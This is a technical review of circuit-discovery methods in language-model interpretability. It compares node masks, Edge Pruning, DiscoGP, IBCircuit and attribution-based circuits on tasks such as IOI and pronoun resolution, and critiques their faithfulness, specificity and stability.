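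After training, a unit stays in the circuit if its log α is above −1.58, the point at which its gate is fully closed in half of all draws. This threshold is lenient enough that a unit with log α = −1 stays with a mask of 1, even though its median mask during training was only 0.12, meaning it mostly passed on its corrupt activation. If many units end up near the threshold, the finished circuit can behave differently from the one that training optimised. The last step closes every unit inside a closed sublayer or head, even if the unit's own gate is open.

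### The circuits in GPT-2 small

The researchers tested three tasks: IOI, choosing the pronoun that fits a name ("So Evan is a really great friend, isn't …"), and completing a span of years with a later year. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one. For the years task, the circuit must give more probability to endings over ten years after the start than to endings over ten years before it.

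| Task | Method | Heads removed (%) | MLP sublayers removed (%) | Hidden MLP neurons removed (%) | MLP outputs removed (%) | Edges removed (%) | KL | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Node masks | 76.4 | 50.0 | 73.6 | 59.9 | 93.7 | 0.466 | 95.8 |
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 43.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.8 | 0.169 | 95.2 |
| IOI | EAP | 19.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.7 | 2.447 | 0.0 |
| Pronouns | Node masks | 77.8 | 75.0 | 91.1 | 86.3 | 94.7 | 0.337 | 98.4 |
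| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 72.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.9 | 0.070 | 98.8 |
| Pronouns | EAP | 26.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 0.148 | 90.3 |
| Years | Node masks | 93.8 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 83.7 | 99.2 | 0.048 | 99.2 |
| Years | Edge Pruning | 75.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.8 | 0.044 | 97.0 |
| Years | EAP | 21.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.0 | 0.086 | 97.1 |

The three circuits are spread differently across the layers. The IOI circuit keeps attention in six layers and MLP sublayers in six, but keeps both only in layers 0 and 5 (counting from zero). The pronoun circuit keeps attention heads in ten layers but MLP sublayers in only three, layers 0, 3 and 7. The circuit for years has only nine heads and keeps nothing in layers 2 to 5.

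On every task, the masks removed a larger share of the hidden neurons than of the MLP outputs. This fits the earlier explanation that a mechanism can occupy a few hidden neurons but spreads over many coordinates of the residual stream.

The circuits are still large. The one for IOI contains 34 heads with 1,421 of their channels (read before the output matrix), 9,735 hidden neurons and 3,699 MLP outputs. A removed unit also still supplies its normal output for the corrupt prompt. The pronoun result therefore shows that nine MLP sublayers carry little information about the gender of the name, but not that GPT-2 small could do the task with those nine deleted.

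### The circuits in larger models

Haider and colleagues also ran the method on two Llama models. The table gives the percentages removed; the figures for hidden neurons on IOI come from adding up the paper's counts for each layer.

| Model and task | Heads | MLP sublayers | Hidden MLP neurons | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 88.7 | 25.0 | 82.3 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 91.0 | 28.1 | 79.6 | 65.1 |
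| Llama-3.2-1B, pronouns | 93.8 | 37.5 | 80.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pronouns | 94.5 | 40.6 | 80.9 | 72.5 |

The researchers conclude that the pronoun task needs a smaller circuit than IOI, and that the larger model can generally be pruned at least as much as the smaller one. Both conclusions hold for heads and whole MLP sublayers, but inside the MLP sublayers, the smaller model's pronoun circuit is larger than its IOI circuit, and the larger model keeps a bigger share of its MLP outputs on both tasks. The researchers chose λ separately for each model and task, so differences of a few points may reflect that choice.

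In GPT-2 XL, the circuit for the years task keeps attention in only four of the 48 layers, but in each of those it keeps all 25 heads, with 97 per cent of their channels. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for the same task keeps nine scattered heads. Masks on whole sublayers did nearly all the pruning of attention in GPT-2 XL, while masks on heads did much of it in GPT-2 small. Training masks at several levels at once can therefore produce a coarse circuit even when finer masks are available.

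For the IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B, Haider and colleagues projected the output of each of the 58 surviving heads directly onto the logits and measured how much it added to the right name's logit minus the repeated name's. Several heads in the last two layers attend to the right name and raise its logit, as the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small do. The evidence for the other roles is less convincing. Haider and colleagues label heads "S-Inhibitors" if they attend to the repeated name and have a negative value on this measure, and say that these heads suppress that name. But suppressing the repeated name would increase the difference and give a positive value. The name-copying heads are therefore the main evidence for the claim that the circuit mirrors the hand-made one.

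### Is the comparison fair?

The way Haider and colleagues count nodes almost guarantees the zeros for EAP and Edge Pruning in the GPT-2 table. Edge methods treat an MLP sublayer as one node and cannot remove a single neuron. To get node counts for these methods, the researchers treat a node as removed only if the circuit no longer connects it to anything. An MLP sublayer in layer 6 of GPT-2 small has 277 possible edges. Keeping a random 5 per cent of all edges would leave it with about 14, and one connected edge is enough for all 3,072 of its hidden neurons to count as kept.

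For the pronoun and IOI tasks, Haider and colleagues' circuits have fewer nodes than Edge Pruning's but more edges. Their pronoun circuit keeps 5.3 per cent of the edges, compared with 1.1 per cent for Edge Pruning's, and their IOI circuit has slightly more edges. Only their circuit for years has fewer. In counting edges, Haider and colleagues assume that all the nodes left in their circuits remain fully connected, which is the least favourable assumption for their method.

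The circuits with fewer nodes also match the full model less closely. A KL divergence of 0.466 means that tokens sampled from the full model are on average 37 per cent less likely in the circuit (as a geometric mean), compared with 16 per cent for Edge Pruning's 0.169. The gap is even wider on pronouns and almost disappears on years. Accuracy doesn't reflect these differences because it only measures which of two answers is more likely.

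Part of the gap may come from L_task, which rewards a clear logit difference in favor of the right name, even if the full model's difference is smaller. The IOI circuit from node masks has a logit difference of 5.0, against 3.6 for Edge Pruning's circuit. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for the full GPT-2 small, though with different prompts. Edge Pruning trains on the KL divergence alone, which doesn't reward a larger logit difference than the full model's.

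The abstract's figures of 33.34 per cent more MLPs and 59.8 per cent more neurons than earlier methods, in the least favourable case, are percentage-point differences from DiscoGP. The first comes from the task about years, where DiscoGP's circuit answered only 61.5 per cent of prompts correctly. The EAP circuit for IOI is an even weaker baseline, since it never scored the right name above the wrong one. It is fair to conclude that node masks find circuits with far fewer active neurons at similar accuracy, though none of the compared methods was designed to do that.

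Haider and colleagues acknowledge that node masks also don't show how the remaining nodes work together, such as which heads read each other's output. They can add this information by training edge masks on those nodes. This step raised the share of removed edges from 93.4 to 97.1 per cent on IOI and from 95.2 to 98.8 per cent on pronouns. Haider and colleagues say these results beat the compared methods, but their own figures for DiscoGP on IOI (98.5 per cent) and Edge Pruning on pronouns (98.9 per cent) are higher.

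### Masks on edges, weights and heads

Several other methods train masks but apply them to different parts of the model or replace the removed parts differently.

| Method | What receives a mask | What replaces a removed part |
|---|---|---|
| Node masks | Sublayers, heads, attention channels, hidden MLP neurons, MLP outputs | Corrupt activation |
| Edge Pruning | Edges between heads and MLP sublayers | Corrupt activation |
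| DiscoGP | Edges and single weights | Zero |
| IBCircuit | Heads, or edges between heads and MLP sublayers | Random noise |

Edge Pruning, from 2024, is the oldest of these and uses the same Hard Concrete gates. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave each node a mask, which multiplies the masks on its outgoing edges. Training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching very small circuits, and the node masks let it drop many edges at once. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning matched ACDC's best circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges.

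Bhaskar and colleagues then used Edge Pruning to compare two ways of prompting CodeLlama-13B, a programming model from Meta, to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". One prompt contained instructions and the other contained three worked examples. Out of 3.87 million edges, the circuit for the instructions had 1,041 and the circuit for the examples had 1,464. The two circuits shared 653 edges, whereas two random sets of those sizes would share less than one on average.

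| Edges kept | Accuracy with instructions (%) | Accuracy with examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Circuit for instructions | 79.3 | 74.5 |
| Circuit for examples | 75.8 | 87.3 |
| Shared edges only | 72.5 | 68.3 |

The researchers infer that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both prompts. The overlap supports this, but with only two possible answers, guessing would be right about half the time. The shared edges keep about 70 per cent of the full model's advantage over guessing when the prompt uses instructions, and under half of it when the prompt uses examples.

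*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024; published at EMNLP 2025) introduced DiscoGP. In each forward pass, DiscoGP rounds every mask to 0 or 1, but it computes gradients as if the masks were smooth. Removed parts contribute zero. One loss term rewards the circuit for giving the full model's answer, and another penalises its size. A third trains the masks so that the parts outside the circuit give the right and wrong answers equal probability.

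On IOI, DiscoGP found a circuit with 1.8 per cent of the model's weights and 2.0 per cent of its edges that predicted the right name every time. The rest of the model scored 49 per cent, about the same as guessing. An ACDC circuit of similar size scored 52 per cent when Yu and colleagues set everything outside it to zero.

A circuit can keep few weights and still use every neuron. A hidden neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 incoming weights. If a method keeps 1.8 per cent of them at random, about 14 remain, and the chance of removing all 768 is roughly one in a million. This explains why Haider and colleagues count every hidden neuron as active in DiscoGP's IOI circuit. They also report a KL divergence of 6.7 for that circuit, while Yu and colleagues report 0.02 for theirs but compare only the probabilities of the possible answers. Over the whole vocabulary, DiscoGP's predictions no longer resemble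 the model's, because its losses do not penalise the difference.

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, avoid the need to write corrupt prompts for training. Their method replaces part of each activation with random noise that has the same mean and spread as the unit's activations over a batch of prompts:

output = w × activation + (1 − w) × noise

Training adjusts all the weights w together, keeping the circuit's predictions close to the full model's while penalising the information that still gets through. The researchers then rank the units by w and keep as many as they want, so one run yields circuits of any size. This ranking also makes IBCircuit usable as a pruning criterion. Their node version covers only attention heads, but the CircuitKIT library also applies the method to single neurons.

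The noise removes more information than a corrupt prompt does because it hides everything that varies between the prompts in the batch. The circuit may therefore also need heads that only track grammar.

In GPT-2 small, IBCircuit preserved performance on IOI better than ACDC when circuits had few heads, but it did worse than ACDC on the years task. Bian and colleagues also replaced the noise with Hard Concrete gates, but they contradict themselves about the result. They report that the Hard Concrete version does better for circuits of more than about 45 heads, then say that noise works better for larger circuits. IBCircuit doesn't need activations from corrupt prompts during the search, but their tests still use them.

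### Does a trained mask find the model's own mechanism?

Training a mask can create a new solution even though it changes none of the model's weights. Suppose four units add +3, +2, +1 and −3 to the logit difference, for a total of 3. Keeping only the first gives 3, and so does keeping only the second and third. Both circuits match the full model's logit difference exactly and share no units, but the model uses all four. With thousands of units, there are far more such combinations. Haider and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which a suitable mask makes a network with random weights perform a task it was never trained for.

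They answer that corrupt activations guard against this. With zeros or averages, the mask may learn to compensate for the unusual states they cause in later layers. A corrupt activation is more realistic, and it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. A circuit that still gives the right answer should therefore contain the parts that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Yu and colleagues, by contrast, consider corrupt activations too lenient. They found that the clean and corrupt vectors on the edges of GPT-2 small are nearly identical on IOI, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 means the same direction). They argue that removed edges therefore still carry information about the task. This is weak evidence, because two sentences that differ in one or two names should produce similar vectors, and the information needed to choose between the names may lie entirely in the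 small difference.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how many different circuits mask training can find. They ran DiscoGP with masks on edges only, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. The two runs produced IOI circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges in GPT-2 small. Both circuits predicted the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 edges, about twice the number expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all of them active in normal use.

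Their own control results make this doubtful. With the first circuit removed, the model scored 46 per cent, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit were a complete mechanism used by the normal model, the score should have been much higher. Either the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit are essential, or the second circuit works only when the mask has removed the other edges.

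One of Chen and colleagues' smallest circuits suggests how masking can create a new solution. They reduced IOI to three edges, which lead from the token vectors through the first MLP sublayer to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from there to the output. With everything else set to zero, this circuit is right on 86.7 per cent of prompts. The head receives nothing through its query and key inputs, so it must attend equally to every earlier token. In Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit, the same head works against the right answer by lowering the logit of the name it attends to. The three-edge circuit may work because equal attention makes the head lower the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's only once, which would favour the right answer.

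Corrupt activations seem to narrow the choice of edges. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within a layer. With corrupt activations, 29 per cent of the edges selected in any run were selected in every run. With zeros, the figure was 4 per cent, although those circuits were also much larger.

The training target also matters. The researchers repeated Edge Pruning on IOI from different random starting points, using corrupt activations each time. When the target was the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, even the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34 per cent. When the target was based only on the right answer, the least similar pair overlapped by 6 per cent, and accuracy was slightly higher. Corrupt activations alone therefore do not lead to one particular circuit. Matching the model's complete predictions rules out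 many circuits that would still get the answer right.

Haider and colleagues use corrupt activations and a loss that combines both targets. In five runs with different starting values on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, they found very similar heads and layer profiles. The circuit is therefore less likely to be an accident of one run, but every run could still arrive at the same artificial solution.

Corrupt activations can also inflate the masked model's logit difference. In the pronoun task, the corrupt prompt reverses the gender. Suppose the supporting units add 4 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and the opposing units subtract 2, and that both change sign on the corrupt prompt. The full model's difference is 2. A mask that keeps only the supporting units sets the opposing units to their corrupt value of +2, which raises the difference to 6. L_task rewards this increase up to its margin,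 while L_faith penalizes it.

The IOI circuit also differs from the hand-made one in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. Haider and colleagues' masks removed all attention in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. That layer contains two of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name in Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit. The other two heads may be enough, or the new circuit may solve the task differently.

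Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning exactly recovered the circuits in two small transformers compiled from written programs, which is some evidence that masks can find a known mechanism. But a compiled model contains little besides its program, so there are few alternative solutions for a mask to find. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that in ordinary models even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the computation. A stronger test would be to change the circuit's activations while the rest of the model runs normally, as Yao and colleagues did for subject–verb agreement.

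## Whether circuits recur across examples and differ between tasks

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test and still describe a task badly. Every prompt might use different units, in which case an average over prompts may fit none of them, or every task might use the same units, so that a circuit for addition reveals little that is specific to addition. Li and Subramani tested both possibilities in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B.

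They used six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a passage (CopyColors), and school science questions from the Easy and Challenge parts of the ARC benchmark. For each task, they scored units on 1,000 prompt pairs and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 hidden MLP neurons. They did not score attention channels separately.

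### Reuse, necessity and the specificity gap

The researchers score every unit separately on each prompt and keep the top K per cent as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consists of all units that appear in at least P per cent of the prompt circuits. The main results use K = 10 and P = 50.

Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Suppose there are four prompts and each prompt circuit has four units:

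| Prompt | Its circuit | Share in the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 3/4 |
| 2 | A, B, C, E | 3/4 |
| 3 | A, B, F, G | 2/4 |
| 4 | A, C, H, I | 2/4 |

Only A, B and C occur in at least half of the prompt circuits, so they form the task's circuit. Reuse is 62.5 per cent. If a unit had to occur in every prompt circuit (P = 100), only A would remain and reuse would be 25 per cent. If the scores were noise, each unit would occur in about 10 per cent of the prompt circuits. Over 1,000 prompts, practically none would reach 50 per cent, so reuse would be zero.

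Necessity compares the damage from zeroing the task's circuit with the damage from zeroing a random control set of the same size:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If the full model answers 90 per cent of prompts correctly, zeroing the control set lowers accuracy to 75 per cent, and zeroing the circuit instead lowers it to 30 per cent, then necessity is (75 − 30) / 90 = 0.5.

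The specificity gap is how much more a task's accuracy falls when its own circuit is zeroed than when another task's circuit is zeroed, averaged over the other five tasks. If zeroing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and zeroing the other circuits lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points. A gap near zero means that the task depends on its own circuit no more than on the other tasks' circuits.

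### Opposite results at the two levels

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse (%) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component-level circuits recur from prompt to prompt but hardly differ between tasks, so Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is particular to a task. They also conclude that neurons are too fine to describe a task as a whole, because few of the neurons in a circuit recur from prompt to prompt, although neuron-level circuits do differ between tasks.

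For the last row of the table, the researchers repeated the test using averages over the tested task's corrupt prompts instead of zeros. The contrast between the levels became slightly larger, so it does not depend on using zeros.

Circuits for different tasks overlapped more when they were made of components than when they were made of neurons. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For components scored with EAP-IG, the circuits for two tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. For neurons, the overlap never exceeded 0.19, except between the two ARC tasks, where it was between 0.35 and 0.56.

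### How much the MLP sublayers explain

Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, and each prompt circuit can include up to 24 of them. Of the 234, 26 are MLP sublayers, which EAP-IG nearly always ranks above the heads. If each prompt circuit consisted of 24 MLP sublayers chosen at random, every sublayer would occur in about 92 per cent of the prompt circuits, and reuse would be 100 per cent. Any two task circuits made of 24 MLP sublayers would share at least 22. High reuse and high overlap in this model therefore largely result from the circuit size. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean expressions and IOI were identical.

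Prompt circuits in the Llama and Qwen models are larger, with 42 or more heads on average. The circuit sizes in the paper's appendix imply an overlap between tasks of about 0.35 to 0.43 in these models, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 in the Gemma models. (The appendix's text gives higher figures, but those implied by the circuit sizes fit the reported average of 0.56.) Despite the lower overlap, the specificity gap with EAP-IG in the Llama and Qwen models ranges from −0.6 to 2.7 points.

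The circuits in Llama-3.2-3B suggest why. All six task circuits share 17 components, 14 of them MLP sublayers, so zeroing any one circuit removes at least half of the model's 28 MLP sublayers. A model this damaged will probably fail at most tasks, whatever its remaining components do. The small gap is good evidence that removing a task's component-level circuit can't switch off that task alone, but weaker evidence that the heads in these circuits do the same work in every task.

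The two levels also differ in how much of the model the intervention removes. In Gemma-2-2B, the component-level circuit for addition consists of 24 MLP sublayers, which hold 92 per cent of the model's hidden neurons. The neuron-level circuits contain 2,242 neurons on average, less than 1 per cent of the hidden neurons. This may explain part of the difference in specificity.

MLP sublayers also complicate the necessity figures. The random control should contain as many heads and as many MLP sublayers as the circuit, all from outside it. For many component-level circuits, this is impossible. The addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B, for example, contains all 28 MLP sublayers, leaving none for the control. If the control used heads instead, the necessity of 0.56 partly reflects that zeroing an MLP sublayer does more damage than zeroing a head. RelP's circuits in the two Gemma models leave enough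 MLP sublayers for a matched control, and their necessity was only 0.11 and 0.08. The figures for neurons are more reliable because there are always enough neurons outside the circuit for a matched control.

RelP's component-level circuits in the Gemma models also had specificity gaps of 13.1 and 13.7 points, far above the average of 5.4. These circuits contain a larger share of heads than EAP-IG's circuits in the same models. Component-level circuits can therefore be partly specific to a task when MLP sublayers do not make up most of the circuit.

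### Removing only what two tasks do not share

Li and Subramani also split each pair of component-level circuits into the components that both tasks use and those that only one uses. For this test, they counted a component only if it appeared in the circuit of every prompt. On five of the six tasks, zeroing the shared components did the most damage. Zeroing the components exclusive to one task generally harmed the other tasks at least as much as that one.

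Addition was the exception. Zeroing the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on addition and 25 per cent of its accuracy on the other tasks. Component-level scoring can therefore isolate a task, at least when the task uses parts of the model that other tasks do not need.

### Three explanations for shared components

One explanation for the overlap between circuits for different tasks is that MLP sublayers do work that every task depends on, such as turning tokens into a form that later layers can use. Another is that one component holds many separate features (patterns it can detect or represent), so two tasks can use the same sublayer without using the same part of it. The tasks may also share a real procedure, such as retrieving a relevant word from the prompt, in which case the overlap would be a finding about the model and not a failure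 of the method.

The neuron results favour the second explanation for much of the overlap, because the circuits for two tasks contain the same MLP sublayers but almost entirely different neurons inside them. However, attribution scores cannot rule out the first explanation. A neuron that makes the same necessary contribution on both prompts scores zero and is left out of the neuron-level circuit, but zeroing its whole sublayer removes it. A sublayer can therefore be selected because of a few task-specific neurons, even though removing it harms every task.

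Mean ablation should do less damage of this kind because it preserves whatever is constant across a task's prompts. But the gap for EAP-IG components stayed at 1.6 points, so losing constant outputs alone cannot explain the result. Mean ablation does still remove general processing that depends on the particular words in a prompt.

The evidence for a shared procedure comes from three heads that belong to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. One of them, in layer 15, directs 74 per cent of its attention to the body of the prompt and favours the words that matter for the task: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean expressions and the names in IOI. This pattern looks like general retrieval. Another head directs 76 per cent of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. The third divides its attention between the prompt body and the start marker. The researchers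 looked only at attention patterns, using 16 prompts per task, and did not examine the 14 MLP sublayers.

Earlier studies often took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. In one study that Li and Subramani mention, the IOI circuit of GPT-2 medium shared 78 per cent of its heads with a circuit for naming an object's colour. But they found that addition and science questions also share many components, so researchers need to compare such an overlap with the overlap between unrelated tasks before treating it as evidence of a shared algorithm.

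### How specific the neuron circuits are

The strongest evidence that circuits are task-specific is that zeroing a small circuit can do more damage than zeroing larger ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the neuron-level circuit for ARC Challenge has about 173 neurons, while the circuits for the other five tasks have about 2,570 on average. Zeroing a task's own circuit removed between 55 and 72 per cent of the accuracy on the two ARC tasks and CopyColors, while zeroing another task's circuit removed between 26 and 31 per cent. The number of neurons removed cannot explain why zeroing the small ARC Challenge circuit did more harm.

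The ARC circuit may still have little to do with science. The corrupt prompts used to find it contain the same question with the answer options in a different order, so neurons that track which letter is right tend to score higher than neurons that supply the knowledge. The finding that the circuit is specific to ARC therefore applies only to this contrast between answer orders.

IOI is an exception. Zeroing its neuron-level circuit did not change accuracy on IOI, so the circuit was neither necessary for the task nor specific to it. This is possibly because the neuron-level analysis covers only MLPs, while attention heads perform most of the computation in this task, as in the hand-made circuit for GPT-2 small.

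Li and Subramani repeated the experiments in Gemma-2-2B with sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons. They used 425,984 residual-stream features from autoencoders that Google had published.

| Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reuse (%) | 91 to 100 on every task | 9.4 | 17.3 |
| Specificity gap (% of the full model's accuracy) | −0.2 | 29.7 | 28.3 |
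| Average size of a task's circuit | about 23 | 2,242 | 226 |

Features were just as specific as neurons and about as necessary, with a tenth as many units. They were reused more than neurons, mainly because of addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. Autoencoders with four times as many features did not change reuse on IOI or CopyColors, but lowered it slightly on addition.

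The autoencoders also did not explain 6 to 53 per cent of the variance in the residual stream, depending on the layer, and the researchers left this unexplained part in place when they removed features. The comparison covers one model, so it is preliminary evidence that better-defined units do not solve the problem of low reuse.

### The 10 per cent cut and the 50 per cent rule

The reuse figures depend heavily on the consensus threshold, which is the share of prompt circuits in which a component must appear. For EAP-IG components, mean reuse fell to 60.8 per cent at a threshold of 85 per cent and to 38.5 per cent at a threshold of 100 per cent. For neurons, reuse was below 2 per cent at a threshold of 75 per cent and practically zero at 85 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent was the only one at which most neuron-level circuits showed any reuse.

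The researchers also varied the share of units in each prompt circuit from 1 to 30 per cent. Larger circuits raised the median reuse of EAP-IG components to 98.0 per cent and made neuron-level circuits less specific. With 30 per cent of the neurons, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 for RelP. With 1 per cent of the components, the circuit for addition was specific in most models. Circuit size therefore affects how much the component and neuron levels differ, but not their order.

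Even the smallest cut, 1 per cent, keeps between 2,294 and 3,502 neurons per prompt, and the 10 per cent cut keeps up to 35,021. By comparison, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in a larger model, and Yao and colleagues reduced the mechanism in pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one head. If most of the neurons in a prompt's top 10 per cent have tiny effects, which of them make the cut will depend largely on noise. Reuse would then be low even if the most important neurons were the same on every prompt.

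The necessity figures support this to some extent. The neurons that recur on at least half of the prompts make up only about 4 per cent of a typical prompt circuit, but zeroing them removes about half of the model's accuracy beyond what zeroing a random set removes. But when the threshold rose to 85 per cent of prompts, necessity fell from about 51 per cent of the full model's accuracy to between 5 and 19 per cent, so many useful neurons must appear on at least half of the prompts but on fewer than 85 per cent.

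### Different methods select different circuits

EAP-IG and RelP both show the contrast between the levels, but they differ on which units matter. Their component scores for the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. For the same task, their circuits had an overlap of 0.23 at component level and 0.16 at neuron level. Two random sets, each containing 10 per cent of the units, would have an overlap of about 0.05, so the match is weak but better than chance. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks resemble each other more than the two methods' circuits for the same task do.

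Part of the disagreement may arise because Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradient on the corrupt prompt, while EAP-IG also uses points between the two prompts. The choice of method also changes the kind of unit selected. In one version of Gemma 2, 98.5 per cent of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLP sublayers. RelP's circuits included more heads and were more concentrated in late layers.

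### Stability under resampling

Another test changes the prompts but keeps the method and task the same. Seth and colleagues ran component-level EAP-IG three times on different samples, for two tasks in each of six models. The average overlap between the resulting circuits was between 0.80 and 0.92, which they describe as strong stability.

These circuits keep 70 per cent of all components, so they would overlap considerably even if their members were random. For N components:

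- Each circuit keeps 0.7N, and two independent circuits share 0.7 × 0.7 × N = 0.49N on average.
- Together they cover 0.7N + 0.7N − 0.49N = 0.91N.
- The expected overlap is 0.49 / 0.91 = 0.54.

The measured overlaps are clearly above the 0.54 expected by chance, but they show less agreement than their distance from zero suggests. Someone pruning the model needs to know whether different runs remove the same 30 per cent of components. An overlap of 0.80 among the kept components corresponds to only 0.59 among the removed ones, and 0.92 corresponds to 0.82. In the least stable case, another run would have kept about a quarter of the components that the first run removed. Two random sets of 30 per cent would have an expected overlap of 0.09 / 0.51 = 0.18, so the choice of components to remove is still far from arbitrary.

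Seth and colleagues have not yet reported the same test for neuron-level circuits. They also drew all their resamples from the same task generator, so the figures measure stability across new names and dates more than across new kinds of sentences.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the instability of EAP-IG to its formula. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 3 in the first half of the path, as the corrupt prompt gradually turns into the clean one, and then stays at 3. The metric's gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so the activation contributes 3 to the metric. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A score called conductance multiplies the change in each half by the gradient in that half and gets 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3.

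Conductance scores also sum to the full change in the metric across any set of edges that carries everything from the input to the output, while EAP-IG scores need not. Wu and colleagues compared the edges selected from four samples of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. The circuits found with conductance overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and were similarly faithful. Some of the variation between samples therefore comes from how the scores are estimated, not from the model.

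### Stable on average, different from prompt to prompt

High overlap between samples and low reuse between prompts can occur together, because averaging over many prompts reduces noise. For example, two neurons might have average scores of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 5 across prompts. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the first neuron outranks the second only 56 per cent of the time on a single prompt, but about 99 per cent of the time when scores are averaged over 256 prompts. Two samples of that size would therefore almost always rank the neurons the same way, even though rankings from single prompts often differ.

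The variation can also reflect real differences between prompts. For example, a neuron might respond only to the name "Mary", which occurs in one prompt out of 20. If it scores 20 on those prompts and 0 on the rest, it averages about 1 over a large sample. Averaging would rank it above a second neuron that scores 0.5 on every prompt. But the "Mary" neuron appears in only 5 per cent of the prompt circuits, so a rule that requires 50 per cent would drop it and could keep the second neuron. Averaging and Li and Subramani's vote can therefore produce circuits with different units, even from the same scores.

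IOI seems to be a case of this kind. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the 256 features that recur on at least half of the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent. Zeroing each prompt's own top 10 per cent of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less probable. The researchers conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence pattern, while the features that select the name change with the prompt. That is plausible, but each prompt's own set is several times larger than the shared one, which may explain some of the difference.

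Faithfulness measured on one prompt can also vary for a harmless reason, because its denominator, the difference between the full model's results on the clean and corrupt prompts, may be close to zero. If that difference is 0.01, a circuit that misses the clean result by 0.2 has a relative error of 20. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values came mostly from such prompts, and that the circuits' absolute errors on them tended to be small. Circuits found separately for each prompt showed the same variation.

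### New wording, different circuit

Changing the sentence pattern alters the circuit more than changing the names in it. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped considerably within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. They saw a similar dependence on wording for IOI and for completing a span of years, and in Pythia-160M.

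Averaging over examples with different patterns may therefore combine several circuits, and the result depends on how often each pattern occurs in the sample. The resulting circuit may also fail on patterns missing from the sample. In one example, the researchers patched in a circuit from another sentence to make a plural verb more likely, but this shifted the model towards the singular. They argue that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task as people define it, because no one can test every wording.

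Training models to have mostly zero weights did not clearly make their circuits more specific to each task. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different wordings of the same task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may have been using the same few parts for everything.

Different edges can carry out the same steps, so the separate circuits that Wu and colleagues interpret as redundant algorithms may implement the same one. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that individual heads in Pythia models gained and lost roles during training while the overall procedure for IOI stayed the same. Comparing lists of units would have missed that continuity. To decide whether a model uses different algorithms for two wordings, researchers would need to work out what the units in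 each circuit do.

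## Pruning by circuit scores

Pruning shrinks a model by deleting parts that contribute little. Circuit discovery ranks parts by how much they contribute to one behaviour, so the lowest-ranked parts seem like candidates for pruning.

### What structured pruning deletes

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero anywhere in a matrix. The matrix keeps its shape, so ordinary hardware does as much computation as before. Structured pruning deletes entire rows and columns, leaving smaller matrices that need less memory and computation.

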